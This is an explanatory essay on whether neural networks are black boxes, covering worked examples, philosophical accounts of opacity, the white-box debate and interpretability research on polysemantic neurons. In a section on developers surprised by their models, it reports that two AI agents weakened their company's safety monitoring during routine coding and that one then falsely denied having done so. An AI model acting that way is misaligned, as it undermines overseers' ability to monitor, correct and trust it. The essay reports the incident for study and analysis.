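# Are machine learning systems black boxes? The gap between building and explaining them

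## What does it mean to call a machine learning system a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. The term comes from electrical engineering and cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. It originally meant a sealed device that an engineer could study only by feeding in signals and recording what came out. People now use it mostly for machine learning systems, especially neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition.

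People may call a machine learning system a black box because they cannot see inside it or because they do not understand how it works. Much of the confusion about black boxes comes from treating these as the same complaint. A company can keep a program secret even if it is simple enough for any schoolchild to follow. An engineer can also inspect every number in a neural network and still have no idea why it mistook a photograph of a cat for a toaster. Understanding how that is possible requires knowing what the numbers are.

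### How a neural network computes

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that uses examples to search for a rule. A neural network is one form the rule can take.

The building block is the neuron, or unit. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, a neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more constant, the bias. It then puts the sum through a simple fixed function and passes on a single number, its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x1 to xn the whole operation is

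activation = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b)

and that is all a neuron does. The name is a leftover from early models of brain cells.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each later layer processes the activations of the layer before it, and the last one gives the output. The layers in between are called "hidden layers" only because they are neither input nor output, not because they are secret.

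The designers choose the architecture (the number of neurons, their arrangement and the function they apply), but training sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this process for the case where each example comes with its right answer. The weights start at some initial values. The network processes examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and a learning algorithm, nearly always a form of gradient descent, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the developers test the network on examples they held back from training. They keep the network if it does well; otherwise they change some settings and train again.

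A large language model is a network of this general kind with a more elaborate architecture. Its input is text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each possible next token, given the preceding text. Calvin University's *Introduction to Generative Modeling* writes this as P(next token | context). The last layer produces a score for each candidate, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a six-number example from Jurafsky and Martin, a score of 3.2 becomes a probability of 0.74 and a score of −1.5 becomes 0.0067. The program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs. Nobody has to label the training text, because the correct prediction is always the token that comes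 next in it. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

Counting biases, and counting the ones that happen to be zero, the network consists of nine numbers. Jurafsky and Martin use the same weights in their textbook, with a final ReLU that makes no difference here. There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can work out everything the network will ever do with them:

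| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, for instance, the inputs sum to 2, so h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − (2 × 1) = 0. In the first row, the sum for h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single perceptron, an early type of artificial neuron, cannot compute it.

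This network can be described by its arithmetic or by the sentence "exactly one input is on". A person could use either description to reproduce the outputs for all four inputs, but only the sentence explains them. If someone asks why the output was 0 when both inputs were on, "Because 2 − 2·1 = 0" is true but doesn't help them understand why. "Because the output is 1 only when exactly one input is on, and both were" answers the question, and also lets them work out that the output would have been 1 if one of the inputs had been off.

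The sentence also makes the arithmetic readable. The activation h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation h2 is 1 only when both are on, and subtracting it twice from h1 then gives 0. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of hidden activations. These activations depend only on how many inputs are on, not on which ones.

The steps are worth having as well as the sentence, because the sentence also fits other networks. For example, a network with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and output = h1 + h2 gives the same four answers by comparing the inputs instead of counting them. Someone who had tested both networks on all four original cases would have called them identical. But when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0.

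The textbook example stipulates the weights, but training would adjust them step by step. Suppose the weight on h2 in the output were still −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output would be 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the loss is the square of the error, it equals 1, and its slope with respect to that weight is 2 × error × h2 = 2. A positive slope means that lowering the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm lowers the weight by 0.2, to −1.2, and that change alone reduces the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. A real training run adjusts all the weights at once and repeats this many times.

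The phrase "exactly one input is on" appears nowhere in this procedure. A developer supplies the right answers and gets back working weights, and could do so without ever having thought of that explanation.

### From nine numbers to billions

A large network uses the same simple kind of arithmetic, but far more of it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, speak of millions or even billions of parameters (weights and biases). At that scale, several things that were easy above become impossible.

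As the number of inputs grows, the table of cases is the first thing to become impractical. Two on/off inputs have four combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. A language model takes in thousands of tokens, each drawn from a large vocabulary, so nobody will list all its possible inputs, let alone check them.

As networks grow, people next lose the ability to work through the arithmetic by hand. Doing one multiplication a second without sleeping, a person would need about 32 years to go through a billion weights once and produce a single token. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by Creel, reports a test proposed by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which a model is "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The nine-number network is simulatable in this sense, unlike a language model.

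Even a faster or more patient reader would understand little more. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer is powerful enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nothing on the tape would be marked "turbulence" or "temperature". Those concepts describe what large numbers of molecules do together, and a person has to bring them to the data or find them there. "Exactly one input is on" is also such a concept. It was available from the start for the small network, because its weights were chosen to compute a known function. The developers of a language model start with a loss function and a large amount of text. No one has written down comparable descriptions of what the model's weights compute, and there may be no short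 ones.

Kästner and Crook distinguish the architecture, which programmers specify, from the structure that emerges in training. The components of that structure take on roles that the programmers do not usually anticipate, and they need not be single neurons or layers. (One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.) A diagram of the architecture is therefore a poor guide to what the trained network does.

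### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) covers systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines. It gives an influential classification of the reasons why people find these systems opaque. Companies or states may intentionally keep a system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them.

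These causes need different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the system, and people who can't read code can learn to or hire someone who can. Neither remedy solves the problem of scale, which remains even for an expert with full access.

A system that is a black box because it is secret is easy to mistake for one that is too complicated to understand. Critics often cite COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as a typical black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in classing it as a black box because it is proprietary. Its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. If that is right, COMPAS needs disclosure, and research on the inner workings of neural networks would not help the defendants.

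Disclosure also has limits. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) object to the assumption that the public chiefly needs the box opened. They argue that published code may be inscrutable to the people it affects, while ride-share drivers have learned to exploit surge pricing without ever seeing Uber's algorithm. The example is a good one, but the drivers know only how the algorithm behaves, having filled in part of the table of cases. That may be enough for earning a living, but it would not have distinguished the counting network from the comparing one.

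### Opaque to whom, and in what respect?

Burrell lists causes of opacity without defining the thing itself, as a philosophy blog post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, complains. The usual definition comes from Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the elements that bear on whatever the person is trying to know or justify. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could not know all of those elements. (Whether neural networks are opaque in the stronger sense is a matter of dispute.)

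On this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person, so the question of whether a network is a black box must specify for whom. The answer can change as people learn more. It also depends on what they want to know. A customer who wants to know whether a higher income would have secured the loan needs different facts from an engineer looking for a fault. One weakness of the definition is the word "all". Read strictly, it makes a process opaque to anyone unaware of just one relevant element, so opacity becomes very common and not very alarming. Humphreys allows that one could define partial and full versions, and in practice most writers treat opacity as a matter of degree.

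Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a computation. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

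Her examples show how errors can go unnoticed at one level while the others look fine. When cosmologists compared two standard software packages that were supposed to compute the same quantity, they found coding errors that the field had not known about. This was a failure of structure, because the errors were in the code rather than the theory. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data. Reading the program would not reveal this fault, because it occurs during the run.

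In Creel's account, someone with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response and so predict how a neural network will classify an image. At least for smaller networks, this amounts to knowing how the code realises the algorithm. But the tracer would still lack an explanation of why the classification succeeded and how much each neuron contributed. People know the *learning* algorithm because they wrote it, but they lack functional transparency because they don't know the *learned* algorithm, which the finished weights carry out.

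Humphreys suggested that breaking a process down into steps would make it transparent. Creel replies that anyone can break any program down into steps, since a computer always follows some path, without learning what the steps do together. The small network supports her point, because readers could see all nine of its numbers before they read that it detects when exactly one input is on.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns, a distinction that Doboszewski and Elder summarise as two dimensions of opacity. The "how" is the way training changes the network in response to data, and the "what" is the patterns in the data that the network ends up using. In the worked example, the "what" is that exactly one input is on, and a person can know this without knowing how gradient descent would reach suitable weights. They could also have a complete log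 of every weight change during training and still be unable to say what pattern the network had learned.

Stein and Raidl concentrate on the "how", which they think philosophers have neglected. Designers may fail to understand the training process even though they have full access to it, so secrecy cannot be the problem. One factor they identify is sensitivity to the initial weights, which means that small differences at the start can grow into large ones later. Two training runs on the same four examples could produce the counting network in one case and the comparing network in the other, because the loss function does not distinguish between them. Researchers also keep finding surprises such as "grokking", where a network rather suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples.

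### Rules, downloadable weights and closed models

A lender's short list of hand-written rules is a simple case for applying these distinctions. The lender approves anyone who has repaid an earlier loan, approves other applicants if their monthly income is at least five times the repayment, and refuses the rest. If the lender publishes the list, applicants can know the algorithm, and a programmer can check the few lines of code that carry it out. A refusal may still baffle an applicant whose income the lender has recorded wrongly, which is a gap in run transparency. If the lender keeps the list secret, applicants see only what goes in and what comes out, so the system is a black box in the full everyday sense. Secrecy is the only problem, however. Boge's question about how the system learned does not arise, because it did not learn, and someone at the lender presumably knows why the threshold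 is five times the repayment rather than four.

A language model with downloadable weights is close to the reverse. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, fix the input, record every activation and repeat the run with one number changed, so run transparency is about as high as it can be. Technical illiteracy still makes the model opaque to most of the public. Scale makes it opaque to experts, who can trace how any output came about but cannot state the algorithm that the weights carry out. Some secrecy may also remain, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data or the intermediate stages of training, which leaves outsiders little chance of finding out how the network learned what it did.

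A user of a closed commercial model sends text over the internet and receives text back. The company may not disclose even the size of the network, which is why a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning leaves GPT-4 and Gemini off its chart of parameter counts. The user also cannot inspect the model's computation, and generally cannot check which version answered or what instructions the company placed ahead of their text. Such a model is a "black box" because of both its secrecy and its scale, and anyone who uses the phrase should specify which they mean. The company could remove the secrecy by releasing the weights, which would put the model in the same position as the previous case, but its scale would not change. The company's own engineers are already in roughly that position. They have the weights, the training data and the logs, so secrecy does not account for what they cannot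 explain about the model.

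## Are deployed networks opaque even to the people who build them?

An AI company's engineers can read every weight in their own model. Even so, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged that the field does not understand how current models work, as *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* points out. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, published it as an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.) The reasoning behind the admission goes roughly like this:

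- Developers choose a network's architecture, its training data and its training objective, but not the procedure that the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs.
- That procedure lies in the weights.
- Nobody has a method that turns all the weights of a large model into a description that predicts what the model will do with new inputs.
- So developers release models without knowing, except in fragments, how those models reach their outputs.

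### Grown more than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say "at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally gets something wrong. He describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research.

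According to Amodei, model developers set the basic architecture (usually some variant of a design called the transformer), the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. The model's mechanisms emerge from those choices. Similarly, a gardener picks the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but can't predict the exact shape it will take. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made much the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, saying that someone growing tomatoes can water the plant and weed around it with no idea how it works.

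Developers do more than the gardening picture suggests. They filter the data, write sample answers for the model to imitate and reward some outputs over others. This work shapes what the model does, but a developer can reward correct sums without knowing any of the methods a network might use to add. People can set the weights by hand in a network as small as the nine-number one, but Quanta Magazine explains that with billions of weights, nobody knows how to choose good values in advance.

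Developers let training determine the procedure a network follows, so they don't automatically have an explanation of it, but they might still find one afterwards. Botanists have likewise worked out a good deal about how tomato plants function, centuries after people began growing them.

The claim that the procedure lies in the weights is less open to dispute. The same architecture can produce fluent prose or gibberish, depending on its weights. A commercial product also contains other parts, such as filters, search tools and the instructions that the company places before the user's text, but people wrote those parts and can explain them in the usual way.

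### Deep Blue's numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue also contained numbers and generated many more as it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares say its engineers would not have added any part without knowing what it did, and that they could have explained exactly what each number meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's behaviour.

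Engineers can tune a chess program automatically and still know what its parameters mean. For example, a computer may find the best value for a number that represents how much a safe king is worth, but the engineers decided what that number represents before the computer tuned it. Training sets the values of a language model's weights without anyone first deciding what each weight represents. Researchers have to discover that later, if the weights have individual meanings at all.

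Even Deep Blue's engineers couldn't foresee its play without running it. But because they knew what its parts were for, they could work out why the program had chosen a bad move and which part to change.

### What would count as a description?

Anyone with a model's weights can predict its output on a new input by running a copy, but that explains no more than "2 − 2·1 = 0" did. A useful description would let a person predict, before running the model, how it will treat a whole class of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. It needn't predict every word. "This model never switches off a safeguard unless the user asks it to" would be valuable, if anyone could read it off the weights.

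At present nobody can explain how deployed networks work, including the people who build them. Researchers can record every parameter and activation, which is more than any neuroscientist has for a brain, but Quanta Magazine reports that these numbers don't explain the network and are of little use for predicting responses to new prompts. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on interpretability, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team's job was to take "mysterious black boxes" and try to understand them. Interpretability researchers have some interest in there being work left to do, but they are also the people who would most like to announce that they had succeeded.

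AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes much further, asserting that none of the findings from a decade and a half of interpretability research has held up. But deployed networks can be opaque to their developers even if some findings have held up, because researchers can be right about a few parts of a model and still be unable to explain the rest.

One such piece concerns why chatbots in 2024 were saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, an independent research lab, looked for the cause in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers had gathered statistics on which sentences or words most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. They then asked the model which number was bigger and looked up the summaries for the most active positions,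 especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest were related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky, who had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought in this way, applauded the demonstration. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The explanation looks like a good one, since the researchers tested it by intervening. But it covers a single mistake, which users found by asking the question and which nobody had predicted by reading the weights.

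### Developers surprised by their own models

OpenAI's own reports suggest that it has no method for working out a model's behaviour from its weights, since it would presumably use such a method before release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on the company's alignment blog, wrote that some failures inevitably appear only when models meet the full range of real-world use, despite extensive testing. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests hadn't captured, and that the company had paused access to it.

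According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine work. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI said this might be an example of what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and would investigate further.

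This pattern, in which an agent continues its task when it should have stopped, is called "over-persistence". The term doesn't explain what in the network led the agent to treat those instructions as permission, or which other instructions would have the same effect. Questioning the agent is of limited help when it has already given one false account. Amodei compares looking for deceit this way to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The agent's answers may contain useful information, but they are not reliable.

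These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ordinary software often surprises its makers too, and OpenAI was writing less than three weeks after the incidents, so it may yet find the cause. But the investigation differs from that of an ordinary bug. A programmer can step through ordinary code until some line does the wrong thing, and can usually see from the line what it was meant to do. OpenAI's staff can also step through their model's computation, but at each step they will find a number with no label to show what it represents.

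### Are neural networks really white boxes?

Some researchers think "black box" is the wrong name for neural networks because they are so open to inspection. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose called them "white boxes". Anyone who holds a network's weights can inspect and change all of them, whereas doing even a little of this with a brain requires opening the skull. Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, had also written that people can analyse and manipulate these networks however they want at practically no cost.

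Researchers can use their access to a network's internals to study and alter it. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which they record activations while a model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another, which has helped them pinpoint where models store certain facts. But this kind of work also shows that researchers can alter a network without understanding it well. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one part, they can sometimes change the model's knowledge of that concept by altering a different part. When they deactivate a component, others sometimes take over its function.

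Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was among those who replied to the essay, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). In an exchange with Belrose, he compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He suggested that most software engineers given a terabyte of compiled code would call it closer to a black box than a white one, even though they can look at every bit and step through the execution.

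Belrose replied that weights are much easier to work with than compiled code, because a developer can retrain a network to do many things. A developer who worries that the old behaviour survives can train a fresh network on the retrained one's outputs, though this is expensive. Byrnes thought that this changed the subject from whether a network can be explained to whether it can be modified. A sealed box with plenty of knobs on the outside is still a black box, while an old thermostat with a broken dial takes thirty seconds to explain even though it can do only one thing.

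Pope's answer to another critic suggests that the two sides meant different things. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* had objected that having the weights is a huge gap away from understanding what goes on in them, and that interpretability research was slow. Pope replied that the essay's point had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He and Belrose meant that white-box *optimisation* gives better control than black-box optimisation, even when the person doing it "has no idea how the system functions internally", because a developer with access to the weights can use gradient descent, while one without access can only try things and see whether the score improves.

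Pope and Belrose can therefore accept that developers don't understand their models. They claim that developers can control the models anyway, which is most plausible in situations that resemble the training examples. In other situations, a low loss guarantees much less, as the counting and comparing networks illustrate. Although OpenAI had white-box access to the models behind the agents that weakened its monitoring, its training evidently had not prevented the behaviour.

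James Henry, a self-described armchair AI researcher, makes a more modest case against the label. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) recalls a university event in November at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups of experts fully understand how modern AIs work. The answer was that no one does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry agreed that no one does, but thought the answer combined two separate claims. The first is that people can't look inside, which is true only of those without the weights. The second is that they haven't finished understanding what they see, which is normal in a young field. Henry wouldn't call a 302-neuron worm a black box, even though biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

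Henry is right about access, and right that "fully" sets a very high bar, so falling short of it need not alarm anyone. But OpenAI's difficulty was more specific, since it couldn't satisfactorily explain why its agents had weakened a safeguard. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for some forty years and still haven't settled how its 302 neurons work, so people with access to billions of weights may also need a long time to understand them.

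### The claim that the problem was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, told President Biden that recent "advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black-box problem, and it later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Martin Casado, one of its general partners, made the same claim at a US Senate forum on 6 December. In his *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) noted that supporters of AI safety rules often point to the "blackbox" nature of models, and answered that recent advances had "now solved this problem", without saying which advances.

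Casado's defense of open-source AI against regulation relied partly on this claim. He argued that when anybody can read a program, thousands of people will pore over each line and find the flaws. That is reasonable for code, because a competent reader can often tell what a line does, but it applies to a model only if readers can also tell what the weights do. Publishing the weights does let more people test the model, though testing is a different kind of scrutiny from reading it line by line.

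Nanda, who researches the problem, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, who said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect". Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

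Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, and those who commented on it agreed that the black box problem had not been solved, but they disagreed about why some people believed it had. Casper thought that Anthropic's publicity for its interpretability research had helped to produce the misconception. Commenters objected that Anthropic's team had been clear about how much remained to be done, and one accused Andreessen Horowitz of simply lying to governments. Casper accepted most of this, but still thought that broad claims about finding interpretable features in large models had probably contributed.

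Casado has since defended a narrower position. In *AI Safety Regulations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that language models are huge and surprise people, "but we can map them to formal systems and we know how they work". He says a transformer does something close to averaging over its training data, and a prompt acts like new evidence that shifts the model's probabilities. This implies that errors should grow where the data are rare.

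That is a real prediction, and making it took some understanding. But the account describes transformers in general. It wouldn't have led anyone to the dates and Bible verses behind the answer about 9.11, because those associations were specific to what one model had learned. Casado himself said in the same Cognitive Revolution interview that people were nowhere close to understanding how language models handle the long tail of rare cases.

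## Why is a trained network hard to read, and are its neurons clearer than was thought?

An engineer who steps through a language model's computation sees a long series of unlabelled numbers. In the nine-number network, we can label each hidden neuron because each has a simple meaning. For about ten years, most interpretability researchers doubted that anyone could do the same for a large network, because so many of its neurons seemed to have no single meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view, which he had helped establish, rested largely on misread evidence. Researchers have debated his claim since.

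### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that make it fire (that is, give it a large activation) and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the inputs seem to share nothing, so researchers call the neuron polysemantic. A famous example is a neuron that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014 that became a standard test subject in early interpretability research.

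Such a neuron is hard to interpret because you can't tell from a large activation what is in the picture. Its label would have to be "cat face or car front". A neuron in the next layer might take input from a hundred such neurons, and the label it would need would be unusable.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features overlap because the network has more of them than neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms, which people often treat as synonyms. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one possible cause of it. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, so each feature could have its own neuron. Feature A might give both neurons an activation of 0.71, while feature B gives the first 0.71 and the second −0.71.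 Each neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic and is hard to label. But there is no superposition, because the two patterns are at right angles and a later layer can recover A and B exactly. Refuting superposition would therefore not show that neurons are readable.

### Three features in two numbers

The smallest case of superposition has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Say the features are "this text is in French", "this text is a recipe" and "this text is about chess". Each gets an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

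- French: (1, 0)
- recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text by adding the arrows of the features present in it. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the two products. The result is 1 when an arrow is read against itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when it is read against either of the others. A ReLU then turns negative readouts into zero.

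| Features present | Stored pair | Readouts (French, recipe, chess) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French, recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes all the interference and the output is exactly right. A French recipe has two features, and each comes out at half strength. A French recipe for a chessboard cake has all three, which cancel out, so the network gives the same output as for a text with none of them.

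The scheme is worthwhile when such coincidences are rare. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Two features coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000, giving a loss of 0.5 each time, and all three coincide in one text in a million, giving a loss of 3. The average loss is about 0.00015. A network that used one number for French, one for recipes and none for chess would have a loss of 1 on every chess text, or 0.01 on average, which is 66 times as much. If each feature were present in half of all texts, the overlapping scheme would be worse, with an average loss of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for the simple one. Most topics appear in few texts, as chess does. Real networks also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for very many arrows that are nearly at right angles and barely interfere.

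The stored pair is hard to read because neither number stands for a single feature. The first is positive for French and negative for the other two features. The second is positive for recipes, negative for chess and zero for French. The arrangement is also arbitrary, since swapping the arrows for French and chess would work just as well. If a network's neurons store features like this, a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron, and has to find the arrows first. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time.

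### The evidence up to 2023

InceptionV1 also contained an apparent example of superposition. In the 2020 article *Zoom In*, Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues showed a feature for cars that appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. They could interpret almost nothing in the network's last layer.

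Neurons in language models seemed no clearer. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small one-layer model and had a rater score its neurons on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. About 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

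### The cat, the car and the letter V

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability startup. MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) describes one of its products, Silico, which lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. Goodfire gains if people believe that models are readable, so it matters who else has checked the claim. Cammarata calls his piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

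Cammarata began by going back to the old examples. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains what went wrong with the old pictures. Researchers had made them with an algorithm that adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs were full of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images regardless of what the neuron actually responded to. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to stay close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for the images that most strongly suppressed the neuron.

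The cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect V shapes. It fired for a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, and round things suppressed it. "V shapes" is a better label than "cat face or car front" because it covers cases that nobody would have guessed from the old one.

The neurons in the car-and-dog example seem to detect objects that squarely face the camera, with matching left and right sides. Cars and dogs in photographs both fit this description, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for each. Cammarata says no later neuron responds to the combination in which the car was supposed to be hidden, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. That is rather damaging, since it means much of the confidence in superposition came from a single example.

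The early researchers were right, however, that the last layer of InceptionV1 was messy. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers still came out that way. He blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the problem worse. After he added design improvements that have since become standard, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. His result shows that a network of this size need not be messy, but it doesn't make the original network easier to read.

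He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead they covered broader categories. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. In a harsher test, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The design has no route around that layer, so all information had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were still easy to interpret. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors of curves at different angles.

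This last result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. By the arithmetic above, a network benefits from overlapping features when they are rare, and curves appear in practically every photograph. So although the theory predicts overlap between recipes and chess, it does not obviously predict overlap for curves.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) points the other way. It reports that sparse autoencoders, applied to the early layers of the original network, uncovered curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed and that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. However, according to 高, Cammarata's team found that features extracted this way respond several times more broadly than the neurons themselves, and 高 suggests that the autoencoder may have manufactured them. Settling this would require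 showing whether later layers use the extra detectors.

### How a neuron gets from flowers to broccoli

Many neurons still respond to an odd assortment of things, and Cammarata attributes most of this to what he calls *recursive generalization*. As a neuron develops, it starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example that 高 retells, a neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers starts responding to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in a field of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron's responses were unrelated.

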